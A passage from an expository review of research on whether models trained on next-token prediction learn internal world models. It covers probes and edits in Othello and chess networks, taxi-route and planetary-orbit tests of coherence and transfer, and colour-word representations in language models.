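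But the network doesn't always seem to compute the board before the moves. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about a square's neighbors might often be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in these late positions, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network probably has more than one way to arrive at a move, some of which use the board.

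### Human chess games and the skill of the players

Random games are unlike anything people write, but a version of Othello-GPT trained on about 140,000 human championship games made illegal moves 5% of the time, and attempts to edit its board went poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that too little data was the cause. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. Each token was a single character, so a move such as "Nf3" took three tokens.

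The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. In a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square held with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when applied to an untrained network.

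Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece at that square. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board missing the piece from 41% to 92%. The edits were not perfectly precise, and deleting one pawn also made the probe's picture of the other pawns less distinct.

The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so such an estimate helps predict the next one. A probe could distinguish players with chess ratings below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69% for a probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activity in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games and added the difference to the network's activity. This barely helped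 in ordinary games, but it raised the win rate from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the network had taken the random opening as a sign of weak players and was predicting weak moves. If so, the network could play better than its original win rate in those games indicated.

### Programs that move a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, applied a similar approach to computer code. Their programs move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid using five commands, such as "move" and "turn right". Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The examples never showed the grid partway through a program. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

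After each command the network wrote, probes used its activity to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe averaged 63% accuracy across these facts and the strongest probe 82%, both well below the figures for the board games. The activity might also contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to work out these facts by carrying out the commands.

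Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move", for instance. They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained fresh probes to read those positions from the same activity. If the activity contained only a list of commands, the probes should have done equally well with either set of meanings. With the new meanings, the linear probe's accuracy dropped from 63% to 53%, and the strongest probe's from 82% to 76%.

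So the network did represent something about what the programs do, not just how they are written. But the strongest probe still did fairly well with invented meanings, so much of its original accuracy may have come from the probe itself. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings but not the network's activity, so their experiment doesn't show whether the network uses these states to choose its commands.

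### A board built from local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move by applying the same rule about trapped discs. Othello-GPT can't work this way over a 60-move game because it has only eight layers. Researchers who traced its computations in 2024 concluded that it probably combines many independent rules of thumb, each limited to a small part of the board. This is known as the "bag of heuristics" interpretation.

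*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a particular unit shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owned the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. The unit also doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas someone who had grasped the general rule would not need to learn it separately for each row.

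Singh and colleagues searched for rules like this automatically. For every unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the unit will be. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-described units with their trees, but it did much worse when they removed those units instead.

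Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules did what they seemed to do. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a row, so they switched off the units that responded to one arrangement. For squares outside the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that arrangement made it legal, compared with 8% where a different one did. The units therefore had roughly the expected effect. But in most positions where that arrangement made the move legal, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and they infer that they are missing other mechanisms. They mention one candidate, a set of circuits found by another researcher that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't work like local rules.

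None of this shows that the network lacks a board. Its rules for legal moves have the form "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one beyond is mine", so they need the board as input. The dispute is about how the network computes the board and how general its knowledge of the game is. Othello-GPT may lie somewhere between a look-up table and a full simulator. It has something like an accurate map of the current position, but it may use a large collection of special cases to work out how moves change that position.

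Some duplication may be unavoidable because a transformer checks all the squares in parallel. Even a network built by hand from the game's rules might need a separate copy of each check for every square. Still, a collection of special cases can fail wherever training provided too few examples.

### Seven model families

If only one network learned the board, we would learn little from it about next-token prediction. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from the small GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with about 7 billion weights. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With less data they did much worse, as the error rates for three of them show.

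| Random games used for training | GPT-2 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 65.8% | 48.2% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| 2 million | 10.4% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| About 24 million | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These models started from random weights. Versions first trained on ordinary text often did worse at learning the game. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6%, even with all the data.

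Yuan and Søgaard also asked whether different models represent games alike. They looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to another's and measured how closely the results matched. Similarity scores ranged from about 70% to 97%, which the two researchers regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games. They did not share an accurate board, and what they did share could have included simpler things, such as how far the game had progressed. The low error rates across seven model families are better evidence that learning Othello from move lists doesn't depend on one particular design.

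### One network with two sets of rules

A language model handles many kinds of text, and the same words may mean different things in each. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built a small version of this problem by training single networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Suppose black traps white discs on C4, D4 and E4. Under the usual rules all three turn black, but in the variant D4 stays white. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

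When a series of moves could come from either game, the best prediction of the next move is an average of the predictions for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Similarly, when a text may or may not call for a translation, a language model has to weigh the possible tasks. To predict well, the network has to estimate which game the moves come from and keep track of the board. Researchers can therefore examine both of Yildirim and Paul's ingredients, task structure and a world model, in the same setting.

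The network used largely the same representation of the board for both games. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game using probes trained on the other, almost as well as with the matching probes. The representations of a square differed mainly where the two games were likely to disagree about it. A small circuit in the middle layers, which included one attention head, carried the information about which game was being played. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit before any move had shown which game was being played, and measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The share for standard Othello was 48% without steering, and they could raise it to 68% or lower it to 1%.

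Another pair of games used the same rules but scrambled the tokens, so each square had a different name in each game. The two sets of probe vectors looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation for each layer, the similarity was 0.98. Randomly shuffled vectors aligned in the same way reached only 0.68, which suggests that the network had learned much the same structure under both sets of names.

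The third variant differed greatly from standard Othello. It deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. Of 20 million random games in this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at the tenth move. On these sequences, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%. The sequences are so rare that tracking the variant's board as well would almost never have improved the network's predictions, and the network had largely dropped it. Steering an early layer toward the variant raised the accuracy for its board to 77%, so the network had kept some ability to compute it.

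These experiments used one size of network, equal amounts of each game and at most two games at a time, so they cannot show how a model would organize the thousands of overlapping kinds of text on the internet.

### What a successful edit establishes

Othello-GPT meets both the information condition and the use condition for representation. The results of the edits to unreachable boards are especially hard to explain without an internal board. This one clear case is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can teach *only* surface patterns in sequences.

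The claim that every network with a readable board uses it would need more support, and there is evidence against it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and played against them with opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. One opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the most probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games. (One illegal move in a whole game was enough, so the network could still be right on most moves.)

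Another opponent chose the moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. It caused an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. If the network relied on the board the probe read, this opponent should have caused more illegal moves than the random one. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they extracted had no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks.

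This result conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where a network only has to produce its next move, while Karvonen found the most accurate board in the middle and later layers. A network might use a board in those layers and leave an unused trace of it in the last one. But Balogh and Jelasity's result shows that researchers have to test each network and each layer with an edit, even in a game where other networks clearly use the board.

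Even a successful edit is limited as evidence. Researchers choose its strength and often apply it to many layers at once, and it may alter more than they intend, as happened with the smudged chess pawns. It also tests whether the network uses a board state, but not what rules the network applies to that state. If flipping one disc inside Othello-GPT leads to the correct new moves, the network can work out the legal moves from the edited board, but it may use either a compact rule or hundreds of local ones.

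### From a board to ordinary text

Yildirim and Paul accept Othello-GPT as evidence that next-token prediction can recover the process behind its data, but raise caveats about extending the result, including that the training games sample a small domain very densely. Yuan and Søgaard's later results lend this caveat some support, since their models still made illegal moves about one time in ten after training on 2 million games. It is uncertain whether internet text covers most everyday situations nearly as thoroughly as 20 million games cover a 64-square board.

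Game notation also describes the board more directly than ordinary writing describes the world. In Othello, each playable square has its own token, and the possible states of a square are easy to list. MetaOthello scrambles the names, but each token still stands for exactly one square. Karvonen's chess networks had to combine separate characters to identify a square, which is closer to ordinary writing, but chess notation still gives the destination square for nearly every move. People seldom describe a room by giving the location of each object, and they leave out most of what a listener can take for granted.

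The legal moves also depend on the position at every turn, whereas much of what a text describes rarely affects the next word. A story may mention a box on a table and never return to it, so a model can predict the rest of the story almost as well without tracking where the box is.

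## Street maps and planetary orbits: testing whether the learned model transfers

A network can predict well even if its model of the world is accurate in some places and inconsistent in others. Probes and edits can miss the inconsistencies because they usually check one position at a time. Some researchers therefore test the network's behavior, checking whether it allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and whether what it learned from prediction carries over to a new task.

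### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training text gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast", but not the intersections in between. One dataset contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes under simulated traffic, and the third and largest contained 91 million random walks.

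The networks did very well by the standards of the board-game experiments. Their most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity with 91% to 99% accuracy.

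But a legal next move can be weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

Telling two such positions apart may require looking many moves ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, guarantees that some sequence of moves is possible from one position but not the other. Causal states apply a similar idea to probabilities.

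Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this theorem. For a history $h$, made up of a start, a destination and the turns so far, let $C(h)$ be the set of continuations in which the network gives every turn a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two routes $h$ and $h'$ that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and requires

$$C(h) = C(h')$$

The distinction test compares two routes that end in different states. On the real map, some continuations are possible after only one of the routes. For example, a taxi may be able to go east twice from one corner but only once from another. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows after that route but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that agree with the map.

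| Training routes | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on every test. The network trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place differently.

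The compression test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations per pair of routes, and a single turn below the 1% threshold failed the pair. If a continuation has 40 turns, the test compares 1,200 turns, so a network that was inconsistent on one turn in 1,700 would fail about half the pairs. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, which is compatible with such rare disagreements, and it scored 100% when the researchers compared only the first turn. The result also depends on the threshold, which is one reason Balogh and Jelasity designed their chess opponents to work without one.

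Training on only the shortest routes partly explains the other networks' low distinction scores. Even a perfect predictor of those routes would give many real streets almost no probability, because turning onto them would be legal but roundabout. This doesn't explain the compression scores, because the shortest way on from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

### Impossible streets and detours

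Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever they could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their program added a street in that direction, choosing the street that kept the rest of the route valid for longest. The map from the network trained on random walks had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that crossed the grid like flyovers.

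The network's errors were not just random slips in copying a correct street map. The researchers tested this by taking routes from the real map and introducing random errors at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was.

In the last taxi test, the researchers forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach, then let the network continue from there. The table shows how many routes were valid.

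| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment in the paper changed 1% of the turns and left the streets open, which makes the result more striking. The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so only about a third of them would have included a detour. Since the success rate fell by 30 percentage points, the network probably failed on most of those routes.

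These failures show that the network trained on shortest routes had not learned a map it could use from anywhere. Its training data contained no wrong turns, and the theory of causal states does not cover histories that never occur in training. The network trained on random walks was trained on wrong turns of every kind, and it handled detours at half its turns, so even an inconsistent map like the one it learned can be good enough for a demanding task.

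Variety in the training data probably matters more than quantity. The dataset with simulated traffic was about ten times as large as the one with plain shortest routes, and the network trained on it was also larger, but that network did no better on compression or detours. Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and played at least 96% of games without an illegal move, however often the researchers replaced its moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and its share of fully legal games fell from 100% to 66% when they replaced 1% of its moves. Vafa suggests that random players reveal the full range of legal moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the Othello result doesn't show whether variety or quantity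 made the difference.

The researchers also ran a version of these tests on language models available in 2024, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state was the set of seating arrangements still possible after the clues given. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4's judgments were therefore inconsistent, but the test can't show whether it represented the possibilities wrongly or represented them correctly and reasoned badly.

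### More training and different training

Longer training on the same narrow kind of route did not help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer for 30 passes through the shortest routes. It scored 0.11 on compression, and 69% of its routes were valid with detours at 1% of turns, almost exactly as in the original study.

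Longer training did help with random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on a similar compression test, compared with 0.50 in the original study. When detours were added at 75% of turns, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original. Some of the original network's incoherence was therefore due to unfinished training.

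Teoh and colleagues think much of the remaining problem comes from the design of transformers, which can look back at every earlier turn instead of summarizing the turns as a current location and destination. They added a second, smaller network that takes the transformer's current vector and the next token and predicts the transformer's next vector, so the transformer has to put everything relevant into its current vector. They prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, this vector contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future. In practice, compression rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under heavy detours rose to 95%. The reconstructed map still had errors, but they were sparse and mostly local.

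Another method is to train a network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In Teoh and colleagues' experiment, this also raised the share of valid routes under heavy detours to 95%, although the compression score stayed at 0.64. The compression score is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a network handles detours.

Training a model to predict further ahead can create false connections. Zhong and colleagues trained a very simple model on two paths, one from A through C to E and the other from B through D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both led to E, although that link never occurred in the data. Adding a penalty that tied predictions to the network's own later states reduced such errors. On the taxi routes, however, their best version scored only 0.14 on compression.

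### Predicting planets without the law of gravity

A good model of the world should also help with questions it was not built to answer. Ptolemy's Earth-centered system predicted positions in the sky well, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it implied the Moon was sometimes twice as close to Earth as at other times. Johannes Kepler later described the planets' orbits accurately as ellipses. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) contrasts Kepler's laws with Isaac Newton's, which cover the same orbits as well as cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

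In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian laws that explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and encoded the positions as 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the true positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

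They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they fine-tuned the network on a small amount of data from a new task and observed how it filled in the rest. This method doesn't read the network's internal activity. Many rules can fit a few examples, so how a learner generalizes from them shows what it treats as similar. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to learn a quantity that depends simply on masses, positions and velocities.

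The network did poorly on 100 small tasks of this kind. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. The network saw the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

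To find out what rule it might be following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's answers. In five samples, the program found five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

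As a comparison, a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test data, and all the answers came from one fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits those answers, the program could easily return a different bad formula for each draw. The five formulas are therefore poor evidence that the network had learned five different laws, though it clearly hadn't learned Newton's.

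The comparison was also somewhat uneven. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so positions alone don't determine the force. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test system, whereas the comparison method received the masses directly. But they also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The best formula for its answers was $F \propto m_1 / e^{r}$, which is still wrong, so the missing masses can't fully explain the network's errors.

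Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the positions from five orbits and ten force values for each orbit, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor. The test was small, and it doesn't show whether the models failed to recognize the quantity or failed to calculate it.

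### When a network finds ellipses and when it finds forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their tokens begin training with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbors.

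In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circle in space appeared as four blurred clumps. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't compute the distance $r$, and so can't compute the force. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because they probed only the token vectors, and later layers may represent positions more precisely.

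They studied the problem further with simple waves in one dimension. For a training set of $D$ tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

If the number of bins doubles, it therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The network builds each prediction on its own earlier ones, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount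 of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every size of dataset they tried.

Even then, the network did not favor Newton's description. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could use.

| Positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These figures come from linear probes, which looked for the size and direction of the force and for quantities that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse to the past path and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it had too little of the path to do so, but enough for Newton's method. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

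$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. The formula also makes the success with two positions less surprising. The pull is roughly the difference between the next position and the straight-line guess, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions can hardly avoid computing something equivalent to the force.

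The network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation. So rewarding accuracy alone would favor the network that represents ellipses. That network still has a model in the structure-preserving sense, since its internal quantities match features of the real orbit. But knowing the ellipse isn't enough to predict how the orbit would change if the sun became heavier.

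Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian network by building in a fact about physics, that the next position depends only on the recent past. They regard this as a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than giving the network the law of gravity. It was enough partly because every sun in their data had the same mass. In the earlier study the sun's mass varied tenfold, and it can't be determined from two positions, so a network would need at least one more. Liu and colleagues did not alter the force variables inside their network or repeat the transfer test, so their work shows that ordinary transformers can represent forces, but not that such a network would apply them to a new task.

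### Equal states and different states

For systems with a limited number of states, Vafa and colleagues give the inductive bias probe a more exact form. They assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labeled histories. They then compare its labels for new histories, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after history $x$, and $\hat{m}(x)$ the label that the fine-tuned network gives it. The two measures are

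$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB, for "respecting state", is high if the network treats equal states alike. D-IB, for "distinguishing state", is high if it treats different states differently. For the walker on a line of five positions, "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, so a network that generalizes by position should give them the same label, whatever that label is. Both measures are needed because a network that gave every history the same label would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

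They tested five designs, each first trained to predict the next token. All but the transformer carry a summary of the earlier tokens from one token to the next.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
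| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five networks had learned to predict legal moves at least 99% of the time, but none came close to perfect scores on both measures. The transformer did worst on the walker, which fits Teoh and colleagues' view that transformers have little need to summarize. The walker scores were high when the line had only two positions and fell as the line grew longer. In Othello, next-token training did not improve the transformer's scores. A transformer that began fine-tuning with random weights scored about the same on R-IB and higher on D-IB, at 0.84.

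### Wrong boards with the right moves

If the networks did not generalize by board position, they may have used something simpler. Vafa and colleagues suspected that they used the next-token coarsening, which treats different states as one if they allow the same next moves. In Othello, suppose a row contains, in order, an empty square, a white disc, a disc of either color, and a black disc. Black can play on the empty square whatever the color of the third square's disc. A network that only has to predict whether this move is legal can ignore that color, although the color may determine whether a later move is legal.

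The researchers took networks trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to write out the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They had recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves.

The label test supported the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states that allow the same next moves and for pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.46 and 0.63 on Othello, and 0.63 and 0.71 on the walker. In both settings, all five designs were worse at separating states with the same legal moves.

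This supports the idea that the networks tend to merge states with the same legal next moves, but they did not merge all of them. If they had, their scores for those pairs would have been close to zero. States that allow the same moves may also be alike in other ways. On the walker's line, positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal moves and are also closer to each other, on average, than pairs of positions that don't. A network that treated nearby positions alike could produce the same gap in scores. The incorrect boards are better evidence, because their errors did not affect the features that determine the next move.

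### Why a readable board may not guide a new task

These results are compatible with the probes that read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly and the edits that changed its moves, because a probe and a fine-tuned network learn under different conditions. Researchers train the probe specifically to find the board, using many examples in which every square is correctly labeled. A network fine-tuned on 100 histories has to infer a rule without any indication that the board matters.

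The network's activity also contains much besides the board. Suppose that its vector after some history consists of a part $s$ that depends only on the board and a part $u$ that depends on how the game got there, such as the order of the moves. A fine-tuned network might compute its score for a new label as

$$a \cdot s + b \cdot u$$

with weights $a$ and $b$. A successful board probe has learned to ignore $u$. With only a few examples, the fine-tuned network may fit the labels just as well while giving $u$ a large weight. Two histories that lead to the same board then share $s$ but differ in $u$, so they can receive different labels. The board is present and readable, but it doesn't control the answer.

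The researchers edited Othello-GPT's board while it was choosing moves, so the edits show only that the network uses the board for that task. It could still rely on something else when it learns to label games.

The random labels are also an unusually hard test of whether a board is useful. They have nothing to do with individual squares, so two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels. A network that represents each square separately would tend to give both boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents the board perfectly. This can't explain a low R-IB, because two histories that lead to the same board would still match on every square.

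Next-token training helped on more natural questions. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a board had more black or white discs, which a network can answer by adding up the squares. A transformer first trained on Othello moves answered correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. It also did better when asked which half of the board held more discs, or which player had more discs on the edge. So something it had learned about the board carried over. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the fine-tuned networks' internal representation of the board to see whether these answers changed, which would have been a more direct test of whether the networks were using that representation.

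## Representations inside models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the true Othello board, so researchers who study models trained on it pick a narrow subject for which a separate record of the facts exists, such as how similar two colors look or where a city is. They then compare a model's internal activity with that record.

### Color words and perceived colors

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether language models give similar vectors to words for colors that look alike. They took the 18 most common color names from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 color chips, and gave each name the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space. Its axes run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow, and distances in it correspond roughly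 to how different two colors look.

Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, compares rankings. Take two pairs of colors, such as red and orange, and red and green. The model agrees with the color space if both rank the same pair as more alike. If $C$ is the share of such comparisons on which they agree and $D$ the share on which they disagree, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = C - D$$

For BERT, one of the three models, $\tau$ averaged about 0.2 across layers when the words appeared in sentences. This means that BERT matched the color space on about 60% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance.

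Yildirim and Paul consider such a weak match significant because color should be an easy case. Its structure is only a set of distances in three dimensions, and people often write about colors. The layout of a room or the behavior of colliding objects is far more complex, so if models recover so little of the structure of color, they probably recover only part of these too.

The figure of 0.2 supports a narrower conclusion than this, because $\tau$ compares whole vectors, and a vector for "red" also encodes the word's grammar and its links with politics and stop signs. Abdou and colleagues found that color words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the color space less well. Their linear map from the vectors to the color coordinates explained about three quarters more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colors. Color was much easier to read from the vectors than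 the 0.2 figure implies, even though it did not dominate them.

The networks had added little of this themselves. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur around it, scored 0.72 on the linear test, compared with 0.76 for BERT's best layer. fastText's $\tau$ of 0.23 was slightly above BERT's average. In a preliminary test, models trained on images as well as text did about as well as the others, so a low score does not necessarily come from a lack of exposure to colors. None of the three main models was trained to predict the next token. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words. The study tests only the information condition.

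In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, a next-token predictor with 175 billion weights, through its answers. Their prompt listed 63 colors, giving the amounts of red, green and blue in each as three numbers, followed by its name. Apart from six basic colors, all came from one region, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name a color from another region. Web pages often list such codes, and GPT-3 might have memorized them, so they also rotated the whole color space, which gave every name a new code but preserved the distances between colors. In a third version, they assigned the names at random.

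GPT-3 named 23% of the new colors correctly in the original space, 21% in the rotated spaces and 11% in the random one. Rotation would have hurt it badly if it had relied only on remembered codes, so it seems to have used the relations between colors, which the random version destroyed. This test comes closer to the use condition than a probe does, because GPT-3 itself had to connect the words with the space. But Patel and Pavlick did not look inside the model, so their test does not identify an internal representation. The scores understate how close the guesses were, because "wine" for dark red counted as an error.

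### Color in more recent models

Yildirim and Paul expected the match to improve in larger and better-trained models. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo examined six models with 2 to 9 billion weights, still far smaller than the leading systems, in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They used people's written descriptions of particular colors and a similarity score from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

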